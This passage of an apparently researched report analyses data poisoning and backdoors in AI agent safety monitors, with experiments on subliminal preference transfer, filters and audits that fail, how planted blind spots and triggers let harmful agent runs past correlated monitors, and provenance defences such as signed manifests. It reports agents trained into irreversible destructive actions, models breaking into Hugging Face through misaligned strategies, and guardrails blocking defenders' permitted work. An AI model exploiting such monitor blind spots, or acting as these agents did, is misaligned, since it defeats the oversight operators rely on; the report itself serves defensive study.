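Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 students also acquired the preference in nearly all combinations. Three newer tests gave uneven results. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. The rates were 74% and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 6% and 38% for Gemma-4-12B. Pro-Stalin data from a GPT-4.1 teacher did not work, perhaps because the teacher did not fully adopt that preference. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the attack increased mentions of many of them and succeeded more often in larger students,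 but its strength for any one figure was hard to predict, so an attacker could not count on passing a particular topic to a particular student.

Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 data-level defences, though that count appears to include the control. The others included word-frequency checks, four statistical filters and a classifier trained on examples of the poison. The classifier completely stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but attacks on the other three topics still got through at rates of 34% to 56%.

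Paraphrasing lowered the rate by more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. Averaged over the four topics in the table, the rate fell from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 mini. These averages are more informative than any one cell, because each cell is based on about 50 answers and a rate near 50% could be off by roughly 14 points either way. The rates after paraphrasing are still high for a preference that should be near zero.

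### Why the filters failed

The word-frequency check and the judge both caught every poisoned example in an older kind of backdoor data that used an odd trigger word. On the Phantom Transfer data, however, even the informed judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of examples, depending on the topic. The basic judge, which didn't have the extra information, flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so the informed judge did hardly better than a false-alarm rate.

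A likely reason is that the preference is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Suppose a phrase appears in 50% of clean answers and 51% of poisoned ones. Finding it in one answer is almost no evidence that the answer is poisoned. Over 52,000 poisoned answers, however, it would appear about 520 more times than the clean rate predicts, while chance would normally account for a difference of only about 114. Training adds up small regularities like this across the whole dataset, but a filter that judges examples individually has to find enough evidence in each one.

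Experiments with numbers support this explanation. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number sequences with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number, so no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbours. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference, while OLMo students acquired 5–36%. At least for Pythia, much of the signal came from how often each number appeared across the dataset rather than from any individual sequence.

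The poisoning in the Phantom Transfer data may be easier to detect than these results suggest. In a follow-up post, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, the team behind the attack acknowledged that some examples hinted at the topic. The pro-Stalin answers, for instance, often used the phrase "forging ahead". The team had not formally tested human reviewers, but Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and model judges could often identify the preference by reading the data.

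These findings are compatible because it is easier to recognise that a dataset is skewed than to remove the examples that skew it. A developer who only has to choose between two trajectory corpora could reject the suspicious one without cleaning it, provided that someone noticed the skew and had a similar clean corpus to compare it with.

### Percentage or count

Draganov and colleagues also varied how much of the data was poisoned. A Gemma-3 student developed about as strong a preference from 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers as from 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both of which are 40% poisoned. In the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, a roughly constant number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of the amount of clean data.

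A commenter on the team's post suggested that clean examples counteract a preference meant to appear everywhere, but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. This explanation fits the loss argument in the previous section and one of the team's results. Poisoned answers to open-ended requests worked much less well when the rest of the dataset was clean than when it consisted of poisoned answers to factual questions. But those factual answers may carry some of the preference themselves, so the result doesn't settle whether the explanation is right.

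The share of poisoned examples doesn't fully determine whether a preference transfers, either. In the number experiments by Feng and colleagues, every sequence came from the biased teacher, yet under full training the transfer failed with 25,800 sequences and was strong with 500,000. The Phantom Transfer comparison shows that clean data can dilute this kind of poison, but it covers only one student, one topic and a twofold change in size, so it does not establish a rule for all broad preferences.

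If 40% of a trajectory corpus had to be poisoned, an attacker would have to supply 400 of 1,000 examples or 8,000 of 20,000. A stranger who contributes a few trajectories or edits some tool descriptions could not supply that many, but a generator could, because it often writes the entire corpus. The threat from this kind of poison therefore comes mainly from whoever runs or instructs the generator, or publishes a finished synthetic dataset.

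A backdoor with a trigger might need less poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues trained students to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, using 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. The preference became more common with the trigger in all four students, and paraphrasing and the informed judge again failed to remove it. The reverse, a preference for Reagan triggered by mentions of Catholicism, worked much less well. Since half the examples were poisoned, the experiment does not show whether the backdoor would still work if only 1% were.

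### What audits of the trained models caught

The same team tried to detect the poisoning after training, and the simplest method worked best. They took models with the ordinary pro-Reagan preference, asked them about their loyalties and favourite things, and had GPT-5 look for anything odd in the replies. GPT-5 flagged all four student models in every evaluation, but it also flagged an unpoisoned Gemma-3 model in 30% of evaluations. It was less good at identifying the preference. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 30% for the poisoned Gemma-3, but never for the other two students.

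Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another and a third scores the conversation, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. With its standard instructions, it gave the four student models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for how much attention they needed. The clean model scored 6.4.

The backdoored models were even harder to audit. Based on replies to direct questions, GPT-5 flagged GPT-4.1 as suspicious in 20% of evaluations, GPT-4.1 mini in 10%, Gemma-3 in 80% and OLMo-2 in none, compared with 10% for the clean model. It never identified the backdoor from those replies, which is unsurprising because the questions did not contain the trigger.

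Guards would be harder to audit. The most successful audit relied on a chat model's descriptions of its own preferences, but a guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" provides no such descriptions. Auditors would have to infer a preference from its verdicts on many trajectories.

### From favourite countries to safety verdicts

Most of these experiments changed models' preferences. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles training on risk-trajectory corpora, because it used agent plans as training data and the trait was a dangerous habit. The researchers trained a teacher agent to prefer deleting things, then had it write 400 short plans for harmless jobs such as listing directories. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word related to deletion.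 They then trained student agents on the remaining plans and gave them ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules.

The students chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of these tasks, compared with 1.2% for the same model before training. When the agents could run tools and see the results, 33.9% of the students' runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. The average effect was positive in every pairing of teacher and student, including pairs of different sizes, but the three training runs behind the 35.5% figure ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Some of the increase came from the format of the training data rather than the habit. Comparison with a control group trained by a teacher without the habit showed that this format effect vanished once agents could investigate before acting, while the effect of the habit remained.

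The filter may have made the problem worse. It discarded between 155 and 336 of the 400 plans from the biased teachers but almost none from the control teachers, so the plans that remained were a heavily selected sample. Dang and colleagues warn that an auditor who reads examples one at a time can miss a signal that the filter created. The lopsided payment corpus has the same problem, except that here a safety measure did the selecting.

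Another set of experiments studied a kind of false judgement, a trait closer to a guard's error than a favourite animal is. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy trained a small Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general prompts. Qwen tends to deny documented facts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A filter removed the only four prompts it found on such subjects, yet the student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% for the Llama model before this training. Other political material in the data may explain some of these denials. Adding 660 answers on the sensitive subjects from a more honest model cut the rate to about 5%. A fairly small amount of directly relevant data could therefore outweigh what the student had absorbed from the rest, although a developer would first have to know which subject needed correcting.

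None of these experiments trained a guard model, which learns differently from an agent. An agent learns to imitate the actions in its training data, whereas a guard reads the trajectory as input and learns to produce only the label, or the label with an explanation. The guard is therefore not trained to reproduce the generator's habits in the trajectory text, though it could still learn a false link between those habits and the labels. One-word labels also leave very little room for a hidden preference, because a thousand safe-or-unsafe labels carry at most a thousand bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

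Written explanations leave far more room for a generator's bias. GPT-5.4 wrote all the rationales for AgentDoG 1.5, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the explanations in GuardSet. If either model tended to excuse one kind of harm, each explanation could read well on its own, yet a guard trained on the whole set could learn to excuse that harm too. The AgentDoG guards are open models that do not share GPT-5.4's weights, so the strongest form of subliminal learning is unlikely. Weaker transfer between model families, as in Phantom Transfer, remains possible and would not require an attacker, since Qwen's denials reached Llama without anyone planting them.

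SingGuard's makers used many generators, which should reduce this risk if the result depends on the share of affected data, because text from the other generators would dilute a preference found in only one. However, two Qwen models checked the labels for the whole corpus, so using many generators would not have diluted a fault in their judgement in the same way.

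## What a poisoned guard model would cost

As of December 2026, there is no known public case of anyone poisoning a dataset for agent monitors, and no published experiment appears to have poisoned a guard model that reads whole trajectories. Researchers have mostly studied other targets. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists attacks on an agent's memory, on the documents it retrieves and on the model that drives it. Another survey, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), describes backdoors that change what an agent plans, runs or sends out. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) covers models that judge other models' behaviour, including agents' actions, and reports that few studies focus on the security of these judges.

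The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because ordinary test scores don't reveal a backdoor and a poisoned guard could be in use undetected. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless by corrupting their training data, though these activists have little reason to target guard models.

### The nearest experiments

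The closest experiment with trajectories corrupted the agent rather than its monitor. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of poisoned demonstrations could make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

Two other experiments corrupted guards that judged only single messages. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for a small toxicity guard, which raised the share of unsafe prompts it called safe from 45% to 83% in the detailed results (the abstract gives 89%). *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for a jailbreak classifier and produced false negative rates of up to 96%, or false positive rates of up to 100% on a chosen kind of harmless request.

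The guard already missed nearly half of the toxicity prompts before the poisoning, which makes that result less dramatic. The jailbreak figures are the best results from many variants. Still, separate experiments show that poisoned trajectories can corrupt a model and that poisoned examples can corrupt a guard. Nobody has tested whether poisoned trajectories can corrupt a guard, and a guard that reads a long trajectory may be harder or easier to corrupt than one that reads a single prompt.

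### How much harm gets through

A planted fault can only cost what a sound guard would have saved. Call the set of runs on which the poisoned guard fails its blind spot. The number of extra harms is then roughly

$$\text{extra harms} = N\,b\,(m_1 - m_0)\,(1-c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of unsafe runs and $b$ is the share of them in the blind spot. A guard without the fault misses a share $m_0$ of the runs in the blind spot, and a guard with the fault misses a share $m_1$. Other safeguards catch a share $c$ of the additional runs that the faulty guard misses.

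The ordinary miss rate $m_0$ isn't small. The standard 4-billion-parameter version of *AgentDoG 1.5* missed 6.3% of the unsafe trajectories in R-Judge and 19.7% of those in ATBench. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 unsafe runs a year, 2% of them happen to fall in the blind spot, and the fault raises the miss rate there from 20% to 95%. With no other safeguards, the fault lets through 15 extra harms, on top of about 200 that the guard would have missed anyway. If other safeguards stop 80% of those 15, three remain.

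An attacker who knows about the blind spot can trigger it on purpose. If the attacker can cause 200 harmful runs that all contain the trigger, the same fault lets through 150 extra harms before other safeguards act. Most of the danger therefore comes from deliberate exploitation rather than from runs that contain the trigger by chance.

### One guard with three jobs

*AgentDoG 1.5* shows how a fault in one guard model could affect other models. Its makers use the guard to check agents while they run, to filter training data for new agents and to score agents during reinforcement learning. They also released the guard openly, so other teams can use it in the same ways.

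When used as an online monitor, the guard reads the whole run just before the agent's final reply and blocks the reply if it classifies the run as unsafe. In one test of 260 cases, it cut the number of unsafe replies from 109 to 70. A guard that missed every unsafe case would have let through only 39 more unsafe replies than this one did.

The filtering job could have longer-lasting effects, because the guard's choices clearly affected the agent trained on the filtered data. The team generated 32,787 pairs of trajectories, each including one meant to show an agent handling a risk safely, and used the guard to check that it did. The team then trained an agent on the 28,705 pairs it kept, together with 50,000 ordinary tool-use runs. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, the trained agent's harm score was 20.3%, compared with 31.9% without the filter and 57.5% before any of this training.

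A guard with a blind spot would presumably keep some examples that it should have rejected. It might, for instance, approve a run in which the agent sorts the invoices but also follows a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The new agent would then learn this as correct behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, the guard's verdict becomes part of the reward. For tasks with a hidden malicious instruction in the agent's environment, the team calculates the reward as

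$$R = 0.25\,US + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U$$

where $U$ measures how well the agent did the user's task and $S$ is the guard's safety score. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. An agent that sorts the invoices and ignores the hidden instruction earns 1. One that sorts them but also changes the bank details should earn 0.5, because $S$ should be 0. If the change falls in the guard's blind spot, $S$ is 1 and both agents earn the same reward, so training no longer discourages the theft.

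For openly malicious requests, the guard's score is the entire reward. Training with these rewards alone raised the agent's refusal rate on AgentHarm from 28% to 59%, so an error in the scores could matter a lot. But a backdoor would affect this training only if its trigger appeared in the training tasks, and a rare trigger might never appear. Nobody has tested whether a planted fault would pass from a guard to an agent in either of these ways.

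If it did, using the same guard to monitor the finished agent would be a poor safeguard, because the agent's bad habit would be one the guard could not detect.

### Two monitors that share data

A company might run a second monitor in case the first one fails. If each monitor misses 5% of unsafe runs and their errors are independent, both will miss the same unsafe run 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

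Now suppose that both monitors learned from the same poisoned corpus and have the same blind spot, which contains a share $b$ of unsafe runs. Both miss every run inside it, and their errors elsewhere are still independent:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = b + (1-b)\times 0.05^2$$

If the blind spot contains 1% of unsafe runs, the monitors jointly miss about 1.25%, or 125 runs in 10,000. That is five times as many as before, although each monitor's own miss rate rises only from 5% to 5.95%. If an attacker can put every harmful run inside the blind spot, $b$ is 1 and the second monitor makes no difference.

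Even without poisoning, it is optimistic to assume that two monitors' errors are fully independent. Hong and colleagues found that in most of the unsafe runs their method missed, the danger came from how several steps combined, such as sending information to a destination the user had not authorised. Many of the same runs would probably be difficult for a second monitor to catch.

Comparing the two monitors' verdicts would not expose the fault either. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined several models to find false alarms, and note that agreement among models cannot reveal a bias they all share. Buying the second monitor from another company helps only if its training data is really different. The histories of AuraGen and GuardSet show that two datasets with different names can depend on the same model.

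### False alarms on chosen work

A poisoner could also make a guard flag harmless work. For example, the guard might raise an alarm whenever an agent used one particular accounting program but work normally on everything else. Customers might then switch to a rival program to avoid the alarms. Huang, Chang and colleagues note that the narrower the attack's target, the less likely the provider is to notice.

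Monitors already raise so many false alarms that a few more could look like ordinary caution. Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, Yan and colleagues found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were on safe runs. Each false alarm takes effort to investigate, and repeated ones can make people less willing to respond to real alarms. Raising the alarm threshold doesn't reliably help, because the monitors often gave safe and unsafe runs similar scores.

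An operator might stop the alarms by exempting the accounting program from monitoring. The guard would then miss real thefts carried out through that program, and the attacker would have created a blind spot without training one into the guard.

During the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines. Nobody had poisoned those guardrails, and they were not agent monitors, but the incident shows how a safety system can block defenders' legitimate work during an attack.

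False alarms are at least easier to discover than missed harms, because a customer whose work is blocked can complain, while nobody may ever learn that an agent changed a supplier's bank details.

### Easier attacks at run time

Many attackers would not need to poison a dataset. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how someone can hide instructions in web pages, emails or PDFs that an agent reads. If a guard misses 20% of such attacks and each attempt is independent, five attempts give the attacker a 67% chance of getting past it at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and each one the guard catches may alert the operator, but trying repeatedly is still much quicker than poisoning a dataset and waiting for someone to train on it, which may never happen.

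This objection is persuasive for today's weaker guards but less so as guards improve. Against a guard that misses only 1% of attacks, the attacker would need about 69 independent attempts for an even chance of success, setting off many alarms along the way. A planted fault could work on the first attempt and keep working until someone retrained the guard, and it would affect every guard trained on the same data. Poisoning therefore suits a patient attacker with a valuable target better than it suits an ordinary thief.

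### Private data

Large developers can train monitors on their own data or, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, do without a specially trained guard. The risk therefore falls mainly on smaller teams that can't afford to build their own datasets, and on anyone who downloads the guards those teams release. Nobody has published a count of the working agents that depend on such guards.

But private data isn't always free of outside influence. Huang, Chang and colleagues attacked a method for quickly retraining classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks, which outsiders often write. They say that Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards. They tested the attack on an open guard model, so their results don't show that it would work on Anthropic's own classifiers, which may have further protections.

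### Other safeguards and human review

A guard model is rarely meant to be the only protection. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges that a check before the final reply cannot undo an action the agent has already taken. It recommends adding checks when the agent uses certain tools, limiting its permissions and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

Permission limits are the best defense against poisoning because they don't depend on what a model has learned. If the invoice agent's account can't change bank details, a guard that misses such changes does no harm. But some agents need dangerous permissions to be useful, such as an agent that updates supplier records, and a fixed rule can't easily distinguish a real update from a fraudulent one.

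Human review offers only limited protection. Reviewers who look only at alarms will never see a run that the guard wrongly marked as safe. Asking people to approve each risky action avoids this problem, but the paid testers in Anthropic's trial seldom refused even clearly dangerous commands. People might do better if they were asked about only a few unusually important actions. Reviewing a random sample of the runs that the guard approved would also help, although a small sample would probably miss a rare fault.

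### Getting the trigger into a run

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the trigger reaches the guard. That is hard to arrange when the agent works only with a company's internal files, or when the guard, like Claude Code's, never sees tool outputs. But if both the agent and the guard read emails from strangers, the attacker can put the trigger and the harmful instruction in the same message.

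The agent could also be the source of the harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its models broke into Hugging Face because they resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, without any outsider telling them to. A guard's blind spot could hide behaviour like this even if the person who planted it had lost interest long ago.

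Reinforcement learning might make an agent more likely to produce the trigger by accident, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. An agent that happened to produce the trigger while doing something unsafe would be rewarded for it. With a very rare trigger, this would probably never happen. An agent is more likely to stumble into a broad blind spot, such as one covering all changes to bank details, but an attacker would need far more poisoned data to create one.

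## Provenance: recording where data came from and whether it changed

Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from, who changed it and when. Several ways of poisoning a trajectory corpus depend on nobody noticing a change, such as a new version uploaded with a stolen token or a copy that a stranger publishes under an abandoned account name. Good records would expose most of these changes, but they help much less against poison that was in the corpus from the start.

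### From a hash to a signed statement

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single label in a corpus of 20,000 trajectories gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as a given file. Anyone who has the right code can therefore check a download by hashing it and comparing the two codes.

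A manifest lists every file in a dataset with its hash, so you can check whether any file is missing or has changed.

Pinning means telling a script to fetch one exact version of a dataset. Hugging Face stores repositories in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, which gives each saved version an identifier computed from its contents and history. A script pinned to the March version of a corpus keeps fetching it after someone uploads a new version in April. If a stranger takes over the account name, the request fails unless the stranger has also uploaded the original version, in which case the script gets the same data as before. A label such as "v1" offers less protection because the owner can move it to other files. Pinning also blocks corrections, so users need another way to hear about them.

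Hashes and pins show that data is the same as before, but they don't show who published it. A digital signature does this with a pair of keys. The publisher uses a private key $sk$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ from the manifest $M$, and anyone can check it with the matching public key:

$$M = \{(f_1, H(x_1)), \dots, (f_n, H(x_n))\}, \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(M)$$

Here $f_i$ is a file's name, $x_i$ is its content and $H$ is the hash function. A user accepts the dataset only if the signature is valid for the manifest and every downloaded file matches its listed hash. The user must get the public key from outside the repository, because otherwise an intruder could replace the data, the signature and the key together.

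An attestation is a signed statement of how someone produced a file. In the open format in-toto, the statement lists files with their hashes and includes claims about them. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework specifies such claims for software, including which system built a program and from what inputs. For a trajectory corpus, one statement might record that a generator wrote a raw file, and another that a filter read the raw file and wrote the training file. If the two statements give different hashes for the raw file, someone changed it between the steps.

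### A three-file corpus

Suppose SafeRuns, the invented account from earlier, publishes a corpus of three files with this manifest (the hashes are invented too, and shortened):

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| trajectories.jsonl | 5,000 agent runs | 7c1e…a94d |
| labels.csv | One safe or unsafe label per run | e03b…51f7 |
| tools.json | Descriptions of 300 tools | 29d8…c6b0 |

SafeRuns signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps off the internet, and prints the public key in its paper.

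Someone then changes 50 labels from unsafe to safe in a copy of labels.csv. The altered file no longer has the hash e03b…51f7, so the check fails. If they also change the hash in the manifest to match, the manifest no longer matches its signature.

An intruder who takes over the SafeRuns account can replace the files, the manifest and the signature. But without the private key, the intruder has to sign with a different key, and that signature fails verification against the public key in the paper. This protects only users who require a valid signature. If the intruder deleted the signature, a script that accepts unsigned data would still load the files. The intruder could also restore an old version that SafeRuns signed, perhaps one with a fault that SafeRuns has since corrected. To detect this, users would need a pin or a version number in the signed manifest.

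In the third case, a contributor supplies 50 poisoned runs before SafeRuns makes the manifest. SafeRuns hashes the poisoned file and signs it in good faith, and every later check succeeds.

| Event | Do the hashes match the manifest? | Does the signature match the publisher's key? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file after signing | No | Yes |
| An intruder takes over the account and replaces everything | Yes | No |
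| The poison was present before signing | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder steals the account and the signing key | Yes | Yes |

### What similar checks cost on web data

Carlini and colleagues proposed hash checks as the defence against split-view poisoning. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the download tool discards any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack but can discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, and most of the discarded images had presumably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass the check.

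Trajectory corpora mostly avoid this problem because their publishers distribute whole files. Converting a file to another format still changes its hash, so a publisher should hash the exact files that users download.

Against frontrunning, the team proposed changing the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker couldn't predict when to edit. If volunteers need an average time $\Delta$ to find a bad edit and the snapshot takes a time $T$, then

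$$\text{share of articles protected} \approx 1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

With $\Delta$ at 2.5 hours and $T$ at 24 hours, this gives about 90%. The estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit after a volunteer removes it.

Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot for a while and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. The data would be a day older, and someone would have to merge the corrections. Both methods also depend on people noticing the bad edit, so an attacker could choose rarely visited articles or make changes that look reasonable. A trajectory corpus that accepts contributions could also hold new submissions for a week. This might catch crude poison, but probably not poisoned examples with correct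 labels.

Maintainers adopted these defences only in part. Six image datasets now publish hashes, which their maintainers added after the team contacted them, but VGG Face and COYO-700M still had none when the team reported the results. The team also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the tool behind 75% of the requests to the domains the team had bought. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the order or the timing of release.

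Both defences assume that the maintainer is honest. In case an attacker takes control of the maintainer's account or computer, the team suggests a public log of each dataset's contents, modelled on the logs that record websites' security certificates. Users could then discover if the maintainer was giving different data to different people.

### Standards for signing and describing data

SafeRuns could sign its corpus with existing software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The format puts one signature over a manifest of file hashes, and the files can include datasets as well as model weights. According to *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, a page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, the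 tool stores the manifest as an in-toto statement.

The format was designed mainly for models, though. OpenSSF describes dataset signatures as a later step, and Maruseac and colleagues say fields for training data sources are still to come. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, proposed extending the signed manifest to datasets and combining it with SLSA. Developers could then look up which models had been trained on a poisoned dataset before using any of them.

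Publishers who don't want to look after a private key can use Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity and records both in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. To check the signature, the user specifies which identity and login provider it should have, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The login account is the weak point, because anyone who controls it can sign. The real owner could find a false signature only by checking the log.

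The industry consortium MLCommons publishes Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Version 1.1, described in the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), can record what a dataset came from, which process made a file and who supplied an individual label. One example in the specification credits labels to a synthetic data generator and includes the generator's version number.

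Croissant strongly recommends hashes but doesn't require them, and advises against them for files that will change. If a corpus added new trajectories to the same file every day, that file would have no hash, even though it would contain the examples that the fewest people had read. The specification also describes a safer arrangement, in which the publisher puts each day's data in a new file and never changes that file.

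A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and the AI version adds models and datasets. If the makers of a guard model listed its training corpora, its users could quickly check whether a newly discovered fault in the data affected them. They would need more than a corpus's name to know which version the guard was trained on. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes AIBoMGen, a research tool that fills this gap by producing a signed bill during training, with hashes and in-toto attestations.

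### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance on AI data security that NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) published that May. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and the partners include the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that publishers sign the original data and that anyone who later changes it sign the revision. They also advise organisations to keep the history in a signed ledger that allows only additions, although they accept that old material may sometimes need to be removed. Organisations should verify the database before every training run, and stop the run and investigate if the check fails.

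The agencies also want dataset providers to certify that their data contains no material known to be compromised, but an honest provider could certify a corpus with an undiscovered backdoor.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the source of several definitions used earlier, gives researchers and developers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. A team would still need one of the formats above to write its provenance records.

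### How much of this people use

MLCommons (2026) reported in February that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata, compared with the roughly 815,000 dataset repositories that Truffle Security's search found on Hugging Face. The count doesn't show how many publishers have filled in the provenance fields, because Hugging Face adds the metadata to dataset pages itself, and a host can generate a basic description from existing documentation. The provenance fields only became part of the format in January 2026.

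*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models declared their training datasets. Of the 3,338 datasets it examined, 34.7% lacked even a README, the file that normally explains what a dataset contains. If guard models declare their training datasets at the same rate, searching these declarations for a poisoned corpus would find only about 7% of the guard models trained on it.

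Erfan and colleagues found better coverage among models with more than 100 downloads. They used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 of these models, and 39.35% of the bills listed at least one dataset. Only 211 bills, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description rather than placeholder text. The field for training information was empty in every bill, which may mean that the tool never fills it in.

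In the most recent published count, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that people signed only about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes made to 100,000 Hugging Face packages in 2023. Hugging Face reported 76.1% of those signatures as invalid, but it hides the keys, so outsiders can't tell why. By comparison, 97.1% of files were signed on Maven Central, a Java software site that generally requires signatures. No count of signed datasets on Hugging Face in 2026 appears to be public.

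### A record for synthetic trajectories

A useful record for a synthetic corpus would cover everything that shaped the trajectories and their labels:

| Item | What to record | How it helps later |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Exact version, settings and date of use, with a hash of the weights if the model is open | Finding everything that a faulty generator wrote |
| Prompts | The full instructions and any example trajectories in them | Checking whether an instruction caused a suspicious pattern |
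| Tool library | The source, collection date and hash of each tool description | Tracing planted wording to its publisher |
| Checking model | Exact version and criteria, with the trajectories it rejected | Seeing whether the filter removed one kind of run |
| Annotators | A code for the person behind each label, with any disagreements | Reviewing all the labels from one careless or hostile person |
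| Later edits | Who changed what, when and why, with hashes from before and after | Undoing an edit and finding the guards that learned from it |

The record needs to cover individual trajectories as well as the whole dataset. If one of SingGuard's 74 generators later turned out to be faulty, for example, a list of generator names wouldn't show which texts to remove. If each text had an entry naming its generator, the team could delete the faulty generator's texts. If the entries also named the examples in each prompt, the team could find texts that other generators had based on the faulty ones.

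Rejected trajectories are worth keeping because they are the best evidence about lopsided selection. For the forty safe payment runs described earlier, the rejected runs would show whether a format checker had caused the pattern, and the prompts would show whether a template had. The team's records would not reveal unsafe runs that a contributor had decided not to submit. Keeping the rejects would nearly double the storage for a pipeline like the first AgentDoG's, which discarded almost half of what it generated.

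Publishing the whole record could help attackers, since the checking model's criteria would show them which checks a poisoned example has to pass. Teams may also have legal reasons to withhold some of it. AuraGen, for example, replaced the names of real platforms for legal reasons. In both cases, a team could publish a hash of the sensitive text and keep the text for an auditor, who could then confirm that the team hadn't changed it since publishing the hash.

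Existing formats can hold most but not all of this information. MIT LCP, a laboratory that makes a tool for writing Croissant files, notes that Croissant's additional vocabulary for responsible AI has no term for whether a dataset contains synthetic data. The laboratory's tool adds one. A metadata checker for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, includes a request that authors take particular care when describing bias in synthetic datasets.

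### What an accurate record can't show

A valid signature shows that whoever controls a key approved certain files, but those files may still be bad. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, make this point about quantised models, which are compressed copies that can run on ordinary computers. The original developer may sign the full model, but someone else usually makes the compressed copy. A dishonest converter could plant a backdoor in the copy and sign it, and the signature would still be valid.

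Software allows a stronger check, because an outsider can rebuild a program from its source and see whether the result is identical to the published file. This works for over 96% of the packages in one release of the operating system Debian. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough about how the publisher had made the file for an outsider to repeat the process from the record alone, partly because the file format has no field for some of the details. In a trial on four repositories, the researchers couldn't reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

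Rebuilding a synthetic corpus would usually be harder. Generators normally choose words partly at random, and a company may change or withdraw a model it offers only online. A team using an open generator could record the random seeds and software versions, which might make an exact rebuild possible. Users of a corpus written by GPT-5.4 would have to take the publisher's word for how it was made. Special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs could reduce the need for that trust, but only for computers the publisher controls.

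Even an exact rebuild would only show that the publisher had described the process truthfully. If the generator has a trait that passes into its data, running it again puts the same trait into the new data. A complete record of the Phantom Transfer data would name the teacher model and include its instructions, which would expose the attack because they specified what the teacher should prefer. If the preference had come from the teacher's own training, as with Qwen's denials, the record would contain nothing suspicious.

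Provenance records still help narrow the search for poisoned data when someone has another reason to suspect it. They can show which datasets contain data from the same suspect generator, and they make poisoning riskier for a contributor who can't easily abandon an established identity.

### The burden on small teams and pseudonymous contributors

The joint guidance is mainly for defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends certified storage devices and quantum-resistant digital signatures, which a small university group with little time is unlikely to set up.

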